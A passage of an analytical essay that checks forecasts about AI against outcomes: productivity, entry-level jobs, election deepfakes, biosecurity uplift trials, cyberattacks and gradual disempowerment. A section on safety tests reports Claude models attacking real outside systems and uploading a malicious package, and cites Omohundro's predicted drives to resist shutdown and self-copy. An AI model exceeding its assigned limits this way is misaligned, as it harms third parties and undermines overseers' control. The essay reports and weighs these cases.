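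$$4.6\% \times 15\% \approx 0.7\%$$

Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for a decade after wide adoption. That is roughly twenty times Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year, although the two measures differ.

Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look dated. He took his estimate of cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and he expected AI to affect fewer than one task in twenty by 2034. But even if AI affects three times as many tasks as he expected, the productivity gain is still only about 2% over ten years, or 0.2 points a year. Reaching Goldman Sachs's forecast would take large changes in both inputs.

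Official statistics can't yet settle the matter. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but by only 1.9% over the year to that quarter. An effect of 0.07 points is too small to detect in figures that vary this much. An extra 1.5 points a year should become detectable if it lasts, though one year of strong growth wouldn't be enough to attribute it to AI.

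Narayanan's slides estimate that if AI is used in 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours and makes those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875%. The top of that 2024 range is already about as large as Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade. The range is wide because people report their own hours of use, and the 25% is an assumption drawn from experiments on selected tasks.

Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it, which gives some support for patience about AI's benefits. Krugman accepts this comparison but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. The great productivity boom after the Second World War didn't depend on radical new technology, and the boom from information technology ended disappointingly early. So a slow start doesn't guarantee a large payoff later, and a surge in productivity may not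 come from AI.

### Wrong forecasts and failures to prepare

The AI Futures Project complains that people who expect gradual change neglect distant dangers. It cites antibiotic resistance, housing shortages and government debt as problems that grew slowly while people put off dealing with them. The group argues that some cheap precautions would be worth taking now even if transformative AI is 50 years off.

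The criticism that the gradual framing leads to poor preparation is about policy, and it can be right even if the gradual forecast is accurate. A government can correctly predict slow job losses and do nothing, or prepare for sudden mass unemployment that never comes. Narayanan himself gives social media as an example of slow response, since researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with its effects. To support the criticism, a critic would have to show that the gradual framing persuaded somebody to delay.

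The early signs of disruption are real, but how much AI contributed to them is uncertain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used payroll records to study American workers aged 22 to 25. The study controlled for shocks that hit whole firms and found that their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations hadn't fallen as much, which suggests that AI may be replacing the routine tasks that firms give beginners.

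But interest rates had risen sharply by then, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. A hiring freeze may hurt beginners most, whatever its cause. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. The studies are compatible, because a large effect on a small group can barely change a national average.

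In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A 13% relative fall in the most exposed jobs is in the direction he predicted, but far short of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. His deadline is 2030, so it is too early to call the warning wrong. He has since put more emphasis on AI transforming and expanding some kinds of work.

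Education has reacted quickly. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, while undergraduate enrolment overall rose slightly. The two-year fall was 18%, which implies a drop of about 7% in the first year. Graduate enrolment in these fields fell by 27% over the two years.

Press reports link the decline in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That's plausible for undergraduates, but they may also be reacting to layoffs with other causes. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, who respond to visa rules as well as to the job market. Enrolment also reflects what students expect, which may differ from what employers will need. If demand for engineers keeps growing, students who stay away because of a forecast will have made the same mistake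 as people who avoided radiology in 2016.

None of this clearly contradicts the gradual framing. Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that, historically, new technologies normally create bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs and go through a dangerous period before regulators catch up. This answers critics who think "normal" means harmless. But it also means that a fall in graduate hiring, a market crash and a safety scandal would all count as normal. Their view can't be tested against job losses until it specifies how many to expect and by when.

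### Losing control slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a worse form of slow change. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI fills more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

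Each step can look sensible, because a firm that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. People's losses of power also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect them. No single event has to look like a catastrophe, and there may be no moment when people clearly should have stopped.

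Jedlička objected that accounts like this leave out opposition. Voters, unions and professional bodies do resist, and the law protects some human roles. Medicare, for example, pays only for a physician's reading. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that resistance works only while the people resisting have something governments and companies need. Twenty months of slow adoption can't settle the disagreement, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument is compatible with adoption taking decades.

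Narayanan and Kapoor think their view calls for more preparation, because AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. In their September 2025 guide, they point out that harmful attachments to AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely expected surge in AI election manipulation hadn't happened. They recommend resilience, and say they should have made clearer that it applies to slow, scattered harms as well as to possible catastrophes. Narayanan also wants governments to respond faster than they did to social media, and to help people learn new skills. He rejects the idea that only something as large as a universal basic income would be enough.

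This answers the charge that the gradual framing encourages complacency, but it is less convincing as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people having many chances to intervene between a new ability and its effects, and gradual disempowerment would remove those chances one at a time. Researchers could watch for this by tracking the share of national income that goes to wages and how often people overrule AI decisions at work. A steady fall in both would be a bad sign, even if it took thirty years.

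## Warnings of catastrophe checked case by case

It could take decades to find out whether gradual disempowerment is happening. Other warnings about AI can be checked now because the harms they described should already have appeared. Critics cite the ones that proved wrong as evidence that people who frame AI's impact as catastrophe exaggerate.

Whether that criticism is fair depends on what each person predicted. An ability warning is a prediction that AI will become able to do something dangerous, which researchers can check by testing AI systems. A harm warning is a prediction of serious damage, so anyone scoring it has to measure the damage and estimate how much would have happened without AI. A civilisation-wide warning is a prediction that AI will kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control away from people. Forecasters can be right about an ability and wrong about the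 harm, and people often remember only the more dramatic reading of a warning.

### GPT-2 and fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text, and declined to release the full version. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said people might use such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords).

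OpenAI gave no dates or probabilities. It called its decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text only about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By August its research partners had found that GPT-2's writing could seem as credible to readers as *New York Times* articles, and five other groups had rebuilt the full model. But OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The company released the full model in November 2019, and no flood of fake news followed. Anyone could download GPT-2 from then on, so OpenAI's caution can't explain why the harm didn't appear.

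This warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but it was partly right, though early, about language models in general. Five years and several generations of models later, one of the four misuses had clearly arrived. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that generative AI could already write phishing messages without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often give them away.

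### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was making it worse. Many countries held elections that year, so people could soon check the warning against what happened.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster. They argued that the main difficulty for influence campaigns is reaching people who will believe false stories, and that AI only makes the stories cheaper to produce. They tested this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections.

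In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Fakes made without AI also outnumbered AI-generated ones, by seven to one in a count of American election misinformation and by more than twenty to one in Bangladesh.

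The best-known deepfake was a phone message that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, PolitiFact reports. If a human impersonator would have charged $200, AI cut the cost 200-fold. Yet nobody repeated the stunt, which is partly why it stood out. The lack of repeats supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about production costs, but the consultant who ordered the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have discouraged imitators.

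A study like this can miss many cases, because *WIRED* could list only the fakes that somebody had noticed, and the most convincing ones are the least likely to be noticed. Another database, covering a slightly longer period, has 133 entries. Machine-written comments are harder to identify than fake videos, so few of them would appear in any database. Counting cases also gives a video seen by ten million people the same weight as one seen by a hundred.

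A fake can also affect people who don't believe it. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties. Deepfakes also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this danger but left it out of their analysis.

They were also checking their own prediction. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) analysed a separate database and also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes are deceptive, though that database also misses fakes nobody noticed. Given these gaps, deepfakes may have had subtle effects on voters, but they are much less likely to have caused the upheaval that many headlines predicted for 2024, because people would have noticed it without a database.

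### Virologists, novices and AI

In biology, forecasters underestimated AI's knowledge and overestimated what beginners could do with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030.

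OpenAI's o3 had already outscored virologists working alone by April 2025, within months of the survey. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties and o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake in giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons.

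The median expert in the institute's study gave a 0.3% chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. Taken literally, the o3 result should have raised the experts' estimate fivefold.

A later survey suggests that actual forecasts didn't rise that much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 other people after o3 had passed the test. The median probability respondents gave for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups may have differed, but people may also find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than when it arrives and they can see what the system still can't do.

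Good answers to written questions don't show that a beginner could carry out the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without an instructor, to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

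Parry and colleagues had asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the result.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish. Four did, compared with five in the other group. There were only 17 virologists, but their forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn.

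The forecasters also expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25, and the trial's results are consistent with that. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the other group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge advantage for novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

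In this case, most novices failed even with the AI companies' safeguards off, so the safeguards can't explain the failure. That explanation remains possible in other cases where a predicted harm didn't appear.

Someone who holds the catastrophic framing could easily make both of the forecasters' mistakes. If she thinks a lack of expert knowledge is the main thing stopping people from making biological weapons, she will expect AI to make a large difference once it has that knowledge, and she can still expect AI to acquire it later than it does. However, the two surveys questioned different people and neither recorded how participants framed AI, so they don't show that anyone made both mistakes. The forecasters overestimated AI's practical help, but success in the trial is several steps short of an attack, so nobody yet knows whether they also overestimated the harm.

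The result may not hold for newer models. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine. A later analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found that the AI models often gave participants wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. These errors partly explain why participants struggled, and newer models may make fewer of them. However, the trial provided equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find.

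When Parry and colleagues told forecasters the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That seems sensible, because the result was evidence about only one of many obstacles.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, gave a much graver warning in 2026 as head of Anthropic. He fears that powerful AI will give malicious but otherwise average people an easy way to kill millions, and that sooner or later one of them will do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the warning and points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened. Because "sooner or later" sets no deadline, the warning could still come true, and no length of time without an attack would prove it wrong.

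### Faster and cheaper cyberattacks

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to score because its analysts use a fixed scale for probability terms. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "unlikely" means 25 to 35%. The table below covers two of its reports, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* from January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* from May 2025.

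| Forecast | Likelihood | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years (2024) | Almost certain | Serious attacks rose, but AI's share is unknown |
| By 2027 AI increases attacks by improving existing methods, with no new kinds of threat (2025) | Highly likely | Right so far |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish by 2027 (2025) | Unlikely | Open |

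In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools that companies use to test their own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. They knocked out some services and broke into some systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

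The NCSC judged that attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness, such as easily guessed passwords, faster, more cheaply and more persistently, rather than finding new ones. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that AI can find in minutes a flaw that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The agency's forecast 18 months earlier was very close to this assessment.

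The forecast about full automation looks less secure. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign, with people involved only in a few important decisions. The NCSC had said that skilled people would need to stay involved, and they did, but only to a small extent. The attacks of autumn 2026 were more automated but also simpler. Since "unlikely" allows for about a 30% chance, even a clear case of full automation would not make the forecast badly wrong.

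Official counts are a poor guide to AI's effect. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports only 80 for the following year. Serious attacks are unlikely to have fallen by three-fifths while AI became much better at hacking, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. The later count also stops on 31 August, just before the rise the agency reported.

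Financial losses may be a better measure. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. In mid-2026, the median expert in LEAP forecast losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Extending the growth since 2022 gives about $27 billion, so the slow forecast was below the trend. The FBI's figure for 2026 will be the first check on these forecasts, though most of the losses will still come from ordinary fraud.

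The NCSC's successful forecast is hard to classify as either alarmed or calm. Its analysts expected substantial harm, but they described AI much as people who hold the gradual framing do, as something that strengthens familiar methods. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, who now warns of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long.

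### Break-ins during safety tests

The most direct evidence on warnings about loss of control comes from accidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

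In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had been misaligned, discounting evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but its assessment didn't cover a separate incident that British government testers reported. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

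These incidents resemble predictions that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous if its designers took no special precautions. He expected it to resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because those actions help with almost any goal, including winning at chess.

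The 2026 incidents confirm part of this by showing that AI systems can pursue an assigned task well past the limits people meant to set, and can do so against real targets. It is now much harder to argue, as a sceptic could have before 2026, that such behaviour appears only in artificial experiments.

But the models in these tests broke into computers because testers had asked them to hack, though they attacked the wrong targets. Omohundro's robot would have started hacking without being asked. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows a model with lasting goals of its own or one trying to stop people from switching it off. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said they would raise their estimates of catastrophe tenfold if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and a break-in during a hacking test falls well short of that.

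People who hold the gradual framing can also explain the incidents. They expect accidents when companies deploy powerful tools carelessly, and the testers' configuration mistake was an ordinary human error. These incidents shouldn't change anyone's forecast very much, because both sides partly expected them. As an illustration, suppose someone who believes that AI will eventually escape human control would have given incidents like these a 90% chance by 2026, and someone who doesn't would have given them 50%. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so a person who started with a 1% chance of eventual loss of control should move to about 1.8%, and one who started at 50% should move to about 64%.

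The harm was also small compared with what forecasters expect later. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both put the chance that it would happen by 2031 at one in four, assuming it happens by 2050. These answers imply very roughly a 16 to 18% chance by 2031. In the XPT, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about human extinction, so forecasters can doubt extinction and still expect serious harm.

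### Have people always predicted doom?

Critics often compare warnings about AI with earlier predictions of disaster that failed. In 1968, for example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill millions in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. Ehrlich can't argue that better crops averted the disaster, because he had written that it would happen in spite of any emergency programme.

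The record of such failures is a reasonable argument for caution about dramatic warnings, though a much weaker argument about extinction. Every prediction of human extinction that has reached its deadline has failed, but if one had come true, no one would be alive to record it.

Forecasts that AI will cause human extinction, including those from the XPT, remain unscored, as do most forecasts of slightly smaller catastrophes. In LEAP's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. For the period up to 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. A few years without such a catastrophe would be little evidence for one of these figures over the other.

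Some people reply to the argument from past failures that the "doomers" were often right. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Companies sold leaded petrol anyway, and it damaged children's health around the world before the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, reviewed 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and judged only four to be genuine. Some of the other 84 were still unsettled, so they can't all be counted as correct warnings.

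Critics of this reply reasonably object that it picks a few successes from an enormous number of predictions, and that those successes mostly concern harms smaller than the end of civilisation. Henderson's record supports taking warnings of harm seriously when someone can explain how the damage would happen. It gives little support to warnings of civilisation-wide harm from AI, because people disagree about how that harm would happen.

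People prevented other predicted disasters. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit the gases under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In a 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists, about two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065 without controls on the gases.

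Molina and Rowland deserve credit for warning of a disaster that never came, because scientists measured the ozone loss, governments cut emissions of the gases responsible, and the ozone layer then responded roughly as expected from the chemistry. Nobody has comparable evidence that action averted the AI harms people feared. Google and OpenAI, for instance, stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the 2024 American campaign, but no one has shown that this prevented a wave of misinformation.

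Repeated trials could provide better evidence in biology. The METR author proposes running studies like the novice trial about twice a year, so that people would see AI's practical help increasing before anyone used it in an attack. He puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million. After seeing its result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the actual figures were much higher, the forecasters would have underestimated AI again, this time on a measure closer to real harm than a written test.
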